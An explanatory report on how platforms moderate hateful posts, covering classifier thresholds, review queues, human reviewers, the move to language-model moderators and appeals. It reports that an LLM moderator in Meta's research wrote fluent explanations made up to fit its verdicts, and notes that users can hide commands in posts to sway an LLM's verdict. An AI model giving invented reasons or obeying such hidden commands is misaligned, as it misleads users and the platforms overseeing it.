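Reducing one error increases the other because the scores of hateful and harmless posts overlap. There are 900 hateful posts and 8,973 harmless ones between the two thresholds, so moving from one threshold to the other changes the decision on all of them. Separating the hateful posts from the harmless ones more cleanly would take a better classifier, since changing the threshold doesn't change any post's score.

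The same score is much more useful for choosing which posts reviewers read. Reviewers who picked posts at random would find one hateful post in every 333. Among the 12,370 posts above the looser threshold, they would find one in every five, about 65 times the rate. Those posts are 1.2% of the total but include 80% of the hateful ones. A wrongly flagged post would take up a few seconds of a reviewer's time instead of being removed automatically.

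Only the order of the scores matters when a classifier sorts posts for human review, so halving every score would leave the queue unchanged. A company that deletes every post above 0.9, however, needs to know how likely a post with that score is to break its rules. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested language models as moderators, examined temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of a model's raw scores by the same constant before they are converted to probabilities. The correction brought every model's probabilities closer to the true ones without changing any verdicts. This helps a company set a removal threshold, but the benefit of human review depended on how reliably a model was less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones.

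Real classifiers rank posts less accurately than the invented one. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewing the 1% of a day's tweets that the best public models score highest would catch only 20 to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages, and that catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least a tenth of all tweets.

Even with the better classifier, there are too few reviewers. Suppose the platform deletes the 2,497 highest-scoring posts automatically and has people check the 9,873 between the thresholds. Meta's reviewers averaged about 133 items a day in 2021, so this would take 74 reviewers for every million posts a day. A platform with a billion posts a day would need 74,000 for hateful content alone. It can review only part of the queue, so which posts its reviewers see depends on the queue's order.

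### How the queue is ordered

Reviewers at Meta used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. The company gave this up because many of the reports concerned minor or plainly harmless posts, and because the resulting decisions were often of little use for training its software, according to Meta. Avadhanula and colleagues gave the formula behind the present ranking by severity, spread and likelihood of violation. It calculates a quantity that Meta calls integrity value:

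integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Meta assigns a severity number to each kind of violation, and a post that breaks no rule has a severity of zero. The true severity isn't known until a reviewer has looked at the post, so the software estimates it, and a post that probably breaks no rule gets a low estimate. The constant keeps a serious post from being ranked last just because few people are likely to see it. The invented example below uses a constant of 1,000 and estimates severity by multiplying the likelihood of a violation by how severe it would be.

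| Post | Estimated severity | Predicted views | Value | Value without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to attack members of a minority | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 | 9,090 | 90 |
| Ambiguous joke about a nationality, spreading fast | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 20,000 | 6,300 | 6,000 |
| The Cologne man's post | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 200 | 4,200 | 700 |

The constant moves the threat from last place to first. The joke is probably harmless, but it still ranks above the Cologne post because so many people are about to see it. In practice, Meta ranks posts by how fast this value is changing, so a post that is getting its views now ranks above one that will get them slowly over a month.

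A post also gets many scores. Meta runs separate models for hateful content, nudity and other violations, plus simple phrase filters, and a score of 0.8 from one may indicate a much lower chance of a violation than 0.8 from another. The system compares each model's scores with reviewers' recent decisions, rescales the scores, and uses the highest result. It updates the scales every five minutes. It also sends reviewers some posts mainly to measure how reliable a model is, since it gets no feedback on a post that nobody reviews.

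After the final of the European Championship in 2021, people abused black football players with emojis that are harmless in most contexts. Engineers quickly wrote a filter for posts that combined those emojis with talk of football, and the system learned from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give it. In a trial that August on about two million review tasks, the method raised integrity value by 13% over the previous one with the same number of reviewers, though the margin of error ran from about 1% to 25%. Meta estimated that the old method would have needed 780,000 more hours of reviewers' work a year to match it.

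*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the program that Facebook used to simulate its review system, describes how Facebook sorts posts into many queues by attributes such as language, region and suspected violation. Reviewers can take only tasks they have the skills for, so how long a post waits depends on who is free. In one simulated case, planners gave an extra queue to a team in Texas, which raised the share of the team's time spent on reviews from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to a decision rose from about three minutes to 22. A team with no spare time falls behind quickly when a news event brings a rush of posts.

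Lykouris and Weng argued that fixed thresholds make this worse, because reviewers get more posts than they can handle on a busy day, and on a quiet day software still decides doubtful posts alone while reviewers have time to spare. They proposed sending a post to a person only if the expected harm of leaving it to software outweighs the delay its review would cause to other posts. In their simulations, this rule did better than rules that ignore the length of the queue, but it wrongly assumes that reviewers always judge correctly.

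### What a threshold implies about harm

A company can work out where to put its removal threshold if it can say how bad each mistake is. Let F be the harm of removing a harmless post, M the harm of leaving a hateful one up, and p the probability that a given post is hateful. Removing the post causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it up causes p × M. Removal is better when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

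If a wrongful removal and a missed hateful post are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. It should be 0.8 if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, and 0.25 if a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal. In the example of a million posts, the looser threshold leads to 8,973 more wrongful removals and 900 fewer misses than the stricter one, so it is better only for a company that thinks a miss is at least about ten times as bad as a wrongful removal.

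Platforms rarely put numbers on the harm of removing an acceptable post or leaving up a hateful one, but every threshold implies a ratio between the two. When Meta required its software to be more certain in January 2025, it was in effect giving more weight to wrongful removals. The choice of model depends on the same judgment. In *Safety-Flag*, Qwen2.5-32B did best under most conditions, OLMo-2-7B did best when harmful content was rare, and Gemma-2-9B did best only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily. The tests used only about 200 English examples from each collection, so the ranking may not hold on a platform. But they suggest that the model that does best on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts may be the wrong one for a site where three posts in a thousand are hateful.

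### Facebook ranks attacks by their target, 2020

M in the formula can be the same for every group or differ between groups. Until 2020 Facebook's software treated contempt for white people much like contempt for black people, because the public rule protected all races equally. Facebook then changed the software but not the rule, according to internal documents obtained by the *Washington Post*. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) described a project called WoW, short for "worst of the worst", in which engineers scored types of attack by their perceived harm. "Gay people are disgusting" now ranked above "Men are pigs" for automatic removal.

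The project aimed to get better at deleting the worst abuse, which in Facebook's list included slurs against black people, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and people of more than one race. In its first phase, announced internally in October 2020, engineers marked contemptuous comments about "whites", "men" and "Americans" as "low-sensitivity". These comments still broke the rule and users could still report them, but software no longer deleted them automatically, which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Facebook acted on 22.1 million hateful posts in the third quarter of 2020, or about 240,000 a day, so the change affected roughly 4% of the total.

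Facebook had several reasons for the project. Black users had complained for years that it deleted posts in which they described discrimination, and some wrote "wipipo" so that the software wouldn't detect the word "white". An internal study finished in early 2018 recorded their frustration, and executives worried that they would leave for Twitter or Snapchat. Outside auditors found in 2019 that Facebook was removing too many posts in which people condemned discrimination. Then, during the protests over George Floyd's killing, an employee's chart showed that two of the three derogatory terms the software removed most often were insults for white people. The advertiser boycott that summer added pressure, but a spokesperson told Business Insider that the project had been under way since 2019.

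Supporters made two arguments. Arisha Hatch of the civil rights group Color of Change welcomed a system that "takes power and historical dynamics into account". In terms of the formula, a missed attack on a persecuted minority does more harm, so M is larger and the threshold should be lower. Danielle Citron, the law professor who had criticised Facebook's rules in 2017, argued that people can't discuss racism if blunt software deletes their criticism of white people. Her argument applies even if no group deserves more protection than another. If high-scoring posts about white people are more often harmless than those about other groups, a company that wants the same precision for everyone has to be more careful about removing them.

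The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, published the opposing case. *Facebook Discriminating Against Whites, Males, Americans in Its "Hate Speech" Policy* objected that the new system openly treats speech about different races, sexes and nationalities unequally, and that the *Post* had offered few specifics for its claim that the old system had favoured white users. The employees' chart is some evidence for that claim, but it counts deletions, which depend on how often people use each insult as well as on how the software scores it.

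Supporters of a single threshold for all groups and supporters of separate thresholds can both appeal to equality, but they mean different things by it. A single threshold treats every post the same way, but it can produce very different error rates if the classifier is worse at judging posts about some groups. Separate thresholds can even out the errors, though they treat two equally insulting sentences differently. Measuring precision for each group could in principle settle the argument about errors, but Facebook published no accuracy figures for its hate speech software and did not collect data on whether it removed some groups' posts more often than others'.

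The argument from harm can't be settled that way, and it has a practical weakness because Facebook described groups by broad labels, while the balance of power between groups varies by country. Muslims, for example, are a small minority in some places and govern in others. The secrecy was also hard to defend. In late 2020, the public rule protected men from contempt as fully as anyone else, but the software did not, and a man who read the rule would not have known this.

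### Instagram lowers its threshold, October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Instagram recorded a five- to tenfold rise in comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, along with more violent content. Meta's software normally hid a comment only if it rated the comment at least 80% likely to be hostile. Meta lowered this threshold to 40% for the region. That worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but hostile comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered it there to 25%, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

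A Meta spokesperson justified the extra cut to the threshold by saying that more of the comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it took a lower threshold to bring them into line with the rest of the region. Muslim employees saw a double standard, since Meta had promised to apply its rules equally everywhere. The *Journal*'s *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) quotes one who wrote on an internal forum, "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed."

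By the formula, a threshold of 80% implies that wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as missing a hateful one, while a threshold of 25% implies that missing one is three times as bad as wrongly hiding one. A company could defend the lower threshold in a region where comments might encourage killing, but even if the scores were accurate, about three out of four comments hidden just above it would be harmless.

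Meta's scores for comments in Palestinian Arabic were probably inaccurate. An audit that Meta commissioned found in 2022 that its Arabic classifiers were likely less accurate for the Palestinian dialect than for others. A classifier that is inaccurate for a dialect tends to give hostile comments in it middling scores. That may be part of why the 40% threshold caught too few of them. The same inaccuracy would also have put many innocent comments by Palestinian users in the range that Meta began to hide when it lowered the threshold.

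By contrast, Meta acknowledged internally that October that it had not been running its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. Hebrew comments therefore received no score from it to compare with a threshold. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh said it had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew that was still online.

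Users soon noticed harmless comments disappearing. One consisted of three Palestinian flags, and two others contained only hashtags such as #Gaza and #ceasefirenow, according to The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023). Meta said it hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules, though the comments the reporters saw mentioned no banned group. The lower threshold is a plausible cause, but Meta never published the comments' scores.

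Meta gave the Oversight Board a somewhat different account. In *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, which the Board decided that December, the company said it had temporarily lowered the thresholds of its hate speech, incitement and bullying classifiers for posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The decision gives no percentages and doesn't mention a lower figure for Palestinians. The Board accepted that the change made Meta less likely to miss violations and more likely to remove permitted posts by mistake.

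Meta also withheld strikes when software removed a video because it matched one already on the company's list, so that people would not lose their accounts over these removals. In *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a companion case about a video of casualties at a Gaza hospital, the Oversight Board agreed that this reduced the effect of mistakes but found it insufficient, because the posts were still removed. Software had removed that video as too graphic and then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier was highly confident. On 11 December, two months after the attack, Meta had still not returned its thresholds to their earlier levels.

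## Human reviewers and the move to language models

Companies have usually sent posts that software can't judge to human reviewers. Facebook had about 4,500 reviewers in the spring of 2017, when Zuckerberg promised 3,000 more after users broadcast killings and suicides live on the site. At the end of that year, Google promised to have 10,000 people across the company dealing with content that might break its rules. By 2020 Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers and Twitter about 1,500, according to a June 2020 report by Paul Barrett of New York University.

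In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the consultancy Accenture employed more than a third of Facebook's reviewers and received at least $500 million a year for the work. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) still named Accenture as a supplier. Outsourcing keeps wages low. In 2019 Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* that the contractor Cognizant paid reviewers in Phoenix, Arizona, $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee earned about $240,000. Outsourcing also lets a platform shrink the workforce without dismissing its own staff. In 2025 the contractor Telus laid off about 2,000 people in Barcelona after losing Meta's work there.

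A company can have many reviewers overall but very few for a particular language. Reuters found in 2018 that Facebook had two reviewers who spoke Burmese in early 2015, when posts attacking the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, were already spreading on the site. Facebook had hired about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of 2018.

### Speed and accuracy

Newton described reviewers in Phoenix who spent about 30 seconds on a post and judged up to 400 posts a day. Each week, auditors rechecked 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a reviewer had made. Facebook counted a decision as right if the auditor agreed with it, and wanted reviewers to be right 95% of the time.

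A sample that small doesn't reliably measure one reviewer's accuracy. If auditors check 60 decisions a week, a reviewer who agrees with them 95% of the time over the long run will miss the target in about one week out of three by chance. Reviewers also knew they could lose their jobs over a low score, which gave them a reason to guess what an auditor would say about a doubtful post.

Lawsuits contain similar figures for other platforms. A former YouTube reviewer alleged in 2020 that she and her colleagues had to judge 100 to 300 videos a day with an error rate of 2 to 5%. A TikTok reviewer alleged in 2021 that she worked 12-hour shifts, watched several videos at once and could spend no more than 25 seconds on each.

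The companies' targets were well above what reviewers achieved on hard cases. Zuckerberg wrote in a letter of November 2018 that review teams decided wrongly in more than one in ten cases, depending on the rule. The rule on hateful content is one of the harder ones to apply, and 30 seconds is little time to find out who is speaking or whom a nickname refers to.

### Psychological harm and the lawsuits

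Reviewers who judge hateful posts usually also see beheadings, child abuse and suicides in the same queues. Selena Scola, who had reviewed posts for Facebook through a contractor in California, sued the company in September 2018, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. Facebook agreed in May 2020 to pay $52 million to 11,250 current and former reviewers in four American states. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000 in further damages. The company admitted no wrongdoing but promised counselling and tools that mute videos and show them in black and white. YouTube settled a similar case for $4.3 million in 2022.

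The American settlement did not cover reviewers elsewhere. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, who had worked in Nairobi for Meta's contractor Sama, sued both companies. According to New America's *Meta's Missteps*, the suit accused them of human trafficking because Sama's job advertisements had not mentioned Facebook moderation or graphic material. More than 180 reviewers from the same office brought another case after Sama gave up the work in 2023, and a Kenyan appeal court ruled in 2024 that they could sue Meta in Kenya. A psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of them. That is a very high number for one office, but he examined people who were already suing, so it can't show how common the disorder is among reviewers in general.

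These injuries are one of the better arguments for automation. Someone has to look at a new kind of atrocity video at least once, but software can spare people from watching copies of it.

### Spring 2020: the reviewers go home

In mid-March 2020 the pandemic emptied the contractors' offices. Facebook and YouTube didn't let most reviewers work from home at first, partly to protect the privacy of the posts they handled. Both companies announced that software would decide more cases without human review. YouTube warned that it would wrongly remove more videos, and it generally didn't give channels strikes for videos that no person had checked.

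YouTube's published figures allow a comparison of the last quarter with mostly normal staffing and the first without it:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

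Removals nearly doubled, and so did the success rate of appeals. The share of removals that people appealed hardly changed, so the higher success rate probably reflects more mistakes among the removals. Restored videos made up 1.4% of removals, but this undercounts the mistakes, because more than 97% of removals drew no appeal and some of those videos must also have been permitted. The figures cover all of YouTube's rules, and hateful content was a small part of the total.

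That August, YouTube said that with fewer reviewers it could either enforce less or accept more wrongful removals. It said it had chosen to accept more wrongful removals where missing a violation could do serious harm, above all in child safety and violent extremism. In September Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing human reviewers back for decisions that needed finer judgement. He also said that more than half of the 11 million videos had come down before anyone watched them. Removals fell to 7.9 million in the next quarter.

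Facebook's removals for hate speech rose from 9.6 million in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second, while its removals for suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to about 900,000. Facebook had relied much more on people to review self-injury cases and was reluctant to let software decide them. It had also extended its hate speech software to more languages that spring, so the missing reviewers explain only part of the rise. Nobody can repeat the YouTube comparison for Facebook, because the company could not always offer appeals during those months.

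### How a language model reviews a post

The software of 2020 was trained on labelled examples without the text of the rule, but a large language model can take that text as input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta did this in their own tests. Their template combines an instruction, the policy and the post into a single text. It also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, number of followers and recent posts, details that a careful reviewer would look up. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict for each step of the policy, an overall verdict and a probability.

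For the Cologne man's post, the model might check in turn that the target is a protected group, that "vermin" is a forbidden comparison and that no exception applies, then conclude that the post breaks the rule. A company can still set a threshold for the final probability, as with any classifier.

Thresholds worked badly at first because the model's reasoning settles the answer before it gives a verdict, which leaves nearly all the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues tried having the model reason through the same post several times and averaging the results. They also tried asking for a first verdict, then answers to specific questions about the post, then a final verdict. In one task, the second method raised the share of rule-breaking posts caught from 5% to 59%, at a threshold where 90% of flagged posts broke the rule.

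The written reasons can also mislead. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct verdicts, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. When they trained it on worked examples first, it kept writing fluent explanations but increasingly made them up to fit the verdict. A user who received such an explanation would learn why a post might break the rule, but not necessarily what led the model to flag it.

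Results improved when the researchers also rewarded the quality of the model's reasoning. On one task, precision rose from 43% to 54% and recall from 58% to 71%. Nearly half of the posts it flagged still didn't break the rules, though the model was small, with about eight billion parameters. The paper doesn't identify the rules involved.

### Changing the rule without retraining

Liu and colleagues explain that relabelling examples for an ordinary classifier after a rule change is slow. Policy staff label a few hundred posts, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week, so getting a few thousand good labels takes several months. With an LLM, the company can edit the policy text instead. After Meta changed its rule on "thieves", for instance, a model working from the written rule would have needed only the new wording to stop treating "migrants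 are thieves" as a violation.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, accept that giving a large language model (LLM) a platform's moderation rules is attractive but argue that it is less simple than it looks. Somebody has to write each new instruction and test it before use. The model also follows its developer's instructions, which take priority over the platform's, and a user can hide commands in a post to influence the verdict. They conclude that LLMs should only assist people, partly because a model can't take responsibility for a decision.

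Training weakens the advantage further. Liu and colleagues got their best results by training models on labelled posts, and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the systems Meta now uses also learn from reviewers' past decisions. A model trained on thousands of decisions under an old rule may keep following that rule after someone rewrites it. Correcting the model should take less data than before, however. In Meta's experiments, training with rewards on a few hundred examples often worked as well as ordinary training on tens of thousands.

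### Different models, different verdicts

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested whether the choice of model affects how hateful a sentence is rated. They built more than 1.3 million English sentences from a template, so that the same insult appeared with each of 125 groups. Some sentences added a call to act against the group, and a smaller set was neutral or friendly. Seven systems scored each sentence for hate from 0 to 1. They were two moderation services, from OpenAI and Mistral, four general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective API.

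The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2, which is a large spread on a scale of 0 to 1. The systems agreed most on sentences with the worst slurs.

| Sentences | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, about Christians | 0.97 (Mistral moderation) | 0.59 (Perspective and GPT-4o) |
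| Hostile, about "woke people" | 0.94 (Mistral moderation) | 0.42 (OpenAI moderation) |
| Friendly, about Ku Klux Klan members | above 0.99 (Mistral moderation) | not given; OpenAI moderation 0.03 |

The systems also gave very different scores to friendly sentences that contained a slur for black people. Claude scored them between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude apparently based its scores on the slur itself, while OpenAI's service based them on the tone of the sentence.

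Different scores needn't mean different decisions, since each company can set its own threshold. But the general LLMs also gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the score at which each one switched from no to yes varied by group. The more serious objection is that Fasching and Lelkes gave the models no definition of hate speech, because they wanted to see what each model took it to be, whereas a platform would supply its own rule. A platform would also be judging real posts, which are messier than the study's template sentences.

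Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, had four general LLMs and four systems built for moderation judge whether slurs in posts were reclaimed or derogatory. They used 300 real and constructed posts, 100 for each of three slurs that black people, gay people and women have partly reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems judged the posts first with a bare description of the task and then, where the system allowed it, with explicit definitions.

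The systems' agreement with the community's majority, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the slur against black people, nearly every system scored below 0. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on 59% of them. Only two systems beat that, both from OpenAI and both given the definitions. WildGuard, a free model built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

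The definitions raised the scores of four systems and lowered those of two. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most, but only because the definitions made it more lenient towards all the posts, including the derogatory ones. The models' explanations also used the definitions' vocabulary whichever verdict they reached, which suggests that the definitions changed the stated reasons more than the judgements.

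These results probably make current systems look worse than they are, because most of the models date from 2024 and several are small. The test was also slightly unfair because the people who labelled the posts had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic instructions didn't include that context. On a real platform, though, a system often won't know this either, and telling it can create another problem. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that cues to a speaker's ethnicity changed some LLMs' verdicts on the same words, though larger models were less affected.

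People also disagree about which posts are hateful. The annotators in Tonneau and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.50. But thousands of reviewers make different mistakes, and some of those mistakes cancel out or are caught on a second review. A single model that replaces them may make the same mistake about every similar post in every country at once.

### Meta hands review to language models

Meta said in the spring of 2025 that it was "beginning to see" LLMs outperform people in select policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to switch only where the new systems consistently did better than existing methods. People would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against the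 loss of an account. The earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and the new ones would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online.

Meta's announcement reported strong early results, but none for hateful content. The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Identifying hateful content takes a different kind of judgement from spotting a fake login page.

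The switch went faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs were already doing about half of the review work and that Meta wanted them to do more than 90% by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, took this to mean that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads. The Decoder's summary of the same story limits the 90% to some types of content, and The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) limits it to "specific content formats". The three summaries leave unclear whether hateful posts are included. The 90% is a share of review tasks, although Hutchinson's headline describes it as a share of staff.

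Staff numbers still fell. Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May, and APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the cuts included people on the teams that deal with abuse. The *Financial Times* put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that the reason was cost and said it was quality.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rules and 100 don't. If Meta's figures apply directly, the AI would remove 990 violating posts and 87 permitted ones. That is a modest improvement on both counts, and it would raise the share of removals that were correct from 90% to about 92%.

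Meta hasn't published the figures needed to check this. It doesn't give the human error rate, so the 13% could be a drop from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%. It doesn't say how many posts the tests covered, who decided the correct answers, or whether the people in the comparison were contractors working at their usual speed. It also doesn't break the results down by rule, so the systems could be excellent on scams and worse than people on hateful content.

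There is also no breakdown by language, so the AI could be much less accurate in some languages than it is on average. For example, suppose it made 20% fewer mistakes than people in languages that accounted for nine tenths of the test decisions, and 50% more in the languages that accounted for the rest. If people were equally accurate in both groups, the overall result would be exactly 13% fewer mistakes.

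That would fit what employees told *The Guardian* in November 2026. According to Harrison Dupré, they said the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One insider called the change "really a mess". Harrison Dupré's account of the interviews has some teams keeping a half to two thirds of their staff, but *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), published by the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24, reports that they lost that share.

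The employees' account also has weaknesses. They spoke anonymously while their colleagues were losing their jobs, and they gave examples where measurements would be needed. Outsiders also can't easily tell which system made a mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the *New York Times* investigated wrongful account bans in July, Meta replied that its older tools had made all five of the decisions the newspaper had asked about. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing its test results by rule and language.

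### TikTok, YouTube and X

The other companies' staffing figures come mostly from reports that the DSA requires. In November 2023 Reuters compared the first set, which listed 16,974 people for YouTube, 6,125 for TikTok and 2,294 for X. The companies count differently, since Google includes people who mostly review English posts from anywhere in the world, while TikTok counted those assigned to EU content. The figures for single languages are more informative. X listed 81 people who could review posts in German, two in Italian and one in Polish.

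The European Commission said in May 2024 that X had cut its moderators by almost 20% since the first report and reduced the number of EU languages they covered from 11 to seven. Australia's online safety regulator had earlier found that between Musk's takeover and May 2023, X's contract moderators fell by 12%, from 2,613 to 2,305, while its full-time moderators fell from 107 to 51. The number of engineers working on safety fell the most, by four-fifths.

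TikTok has moved in the same direction as Meta. It laid off hundreds of people in Malaysia in 2024, most of them moderators, and announced in 2025 that it would cut hundreds of safety jobs in Britain. About 150 moderators in Berlin went on strike that summer over plans to replace them with AI and outside contractors. TikTok said that automation already made about 85% of its removals. YouTube has announced nothing on the scale of Meta's plan.

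### The Oversight Board's consultation

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board asked for public comments on how companies should use LLMs to moderate posts, for a report addressed to the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists the possible benefits: fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users, less harm to reviewers, and better moderation in languages that now get little of it. The risks it lists include bias, invented facts, and poor understanding of sarcasm and coded language. The Board also doubts whether the systems can be trusted in a crisis. It says it has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so its report may contain evidence that outsiders lack, if Meta lets the Board publish it.

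One question was how to test and audit such systems. CyberWell (2026), which campaigns against antisemitism online, answered with a case that would make a good test. An AI-generated video on Instagram showed Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji, which some users write in place of "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. The caption contains no slur and names no group, so a human or machine reviewer has to recognise the place and know what the emoji stands for.

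## Appeals and outside review of decisions

Users can challenge a decision made by software or by a person, first by asking the company to review it again. After that, users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can appeal to the Oversight Board, and users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. These routes are open both to people whose posts were removed and to people whose reports were rejected.

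| Route | Who decides | On what material | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own review | Its software or reviewers | The post and, on Meta's platforms, any context the author adds | The company carries out its own decision |
| Oversight Board | Five members, then a majority of the whole Board | The post, users' statements, Meta's answers and internal guidance, public comments, outside research | Yes for the post, no for wider recommendations |
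| Article 21 body | The staff of an independent organisation | The post, if they can get it, and the platform's rules | No, but the platform must engage in good faith |

### The company's second look

In 2023 Meta began letting people who appeal explain what they meant, for example that they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. The Oversight Board had asked for this after a case about a satirical meme. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, 80% of the people who appealed against removals for hateful conduct in February 2024 added an explanation. These explanations give reviewers some evidence of intent, although a writer who meant the insult can also claim to have been condemning it.

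Since early 2025, Meta has let first-time offenders avoid a strike by completing a short educational exercise, except when they break the most serious rules. An author whose post Meta removed by mistake may well choose the exercise over an appeal, and the mistake is then not counted among successful appeals.

An appeal is also harder to write if the notice names the wrong rule. The Board asked Meta to build a tool for correcting such notices. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it had dropped the idea because these errors were infrequent and it had other priorities.

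People who report posts are in a weaker position, because a reviewer may never see their reports or appeals. In two cases about migration that the Board decided in 2025, Meta did not prioritize the reports or appeals for review and did not tell the users this. The Board said Meta should tell people when nobody has reviewed their report. Otherwise the neighbour in Cologne might think a person had read the "vermin" post and found it acceptable.

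### How the Oversight Board works

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take back money it has already committed. Meta has promised at least $35 million a year through 2027, according to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. The Board had 21 members in April 2025. No other social media company has submitted to its review.

The Board can't hear every appeal, so it gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's rules (Oversight Board, *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, 2026). When the Board takes a case, Meta sometimes reviews the post again and reverses its decision, and the Board then publishes a short summary decision.

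In a full case, members of Meta's Oversight Board first ask whether the post breaks Meta's rules. They then apply a test from international human rights law, which requires that a restriction on speech rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. For hateful content, the Board also uses the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN guide with six factors for judging how dangerous a statement is, such as who the speaker is and how far the words spread. Meta must carry out the Board's decision on the post and, where it can, applies it to identical posts in the same context. The Board's recommendations about rules and enforcement are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

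### Cases with different outcomes

On 23 April 2025, the Oversight Board published decisions on 11 posts, its first since Meta changed its rules that January. The Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* lists the outcomes. The rule changes did not affect any of them, but the Board criticised the changes at the same time.

In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority of the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove two posts about migration that the company had left up. The first was a meme from the Facebook page of Confederation, a far-right Polish alliance, that used a Polish word for black people which dictionaries now mark as offensive. The second, from a German page, said that Germany needed no more "gang rape specialists".

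The decision on the Polish post depended on whether the word is a slur. Meta had considered adding it to its Polish slur list in 2023 but decided against it, because people had historically used the word neutrally and because the software might then remove similar words. The majority found that it is a slur, based on the dictionaries, guidance from the Polish Language Council and the views of black Poles. It said the post would have been acceptable without the word. A minority replied that a word can be offensive without meeting Meta's definition of a slur, which requires that it inherently creates an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation.

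Meta bans calling migrants sexual predators, but the ban doesn't apply if the writer means less than half of them. Its unpublished guidance tells reviewers to leave a post up when the share is unclear. Meta left the German post up under this guidance because the wording left unclear whether the writer meant all, most or some migrants. The Oversight Board's majority thought that a statement about migrants refers to migrants in general unless it includes a qualifier such as "some". It asked Meta to reverse the presumption, so that writers would have to make clear that they meant only a minority. The dissenting members thought this would burden people who want to talk about crime and immigration during an election.

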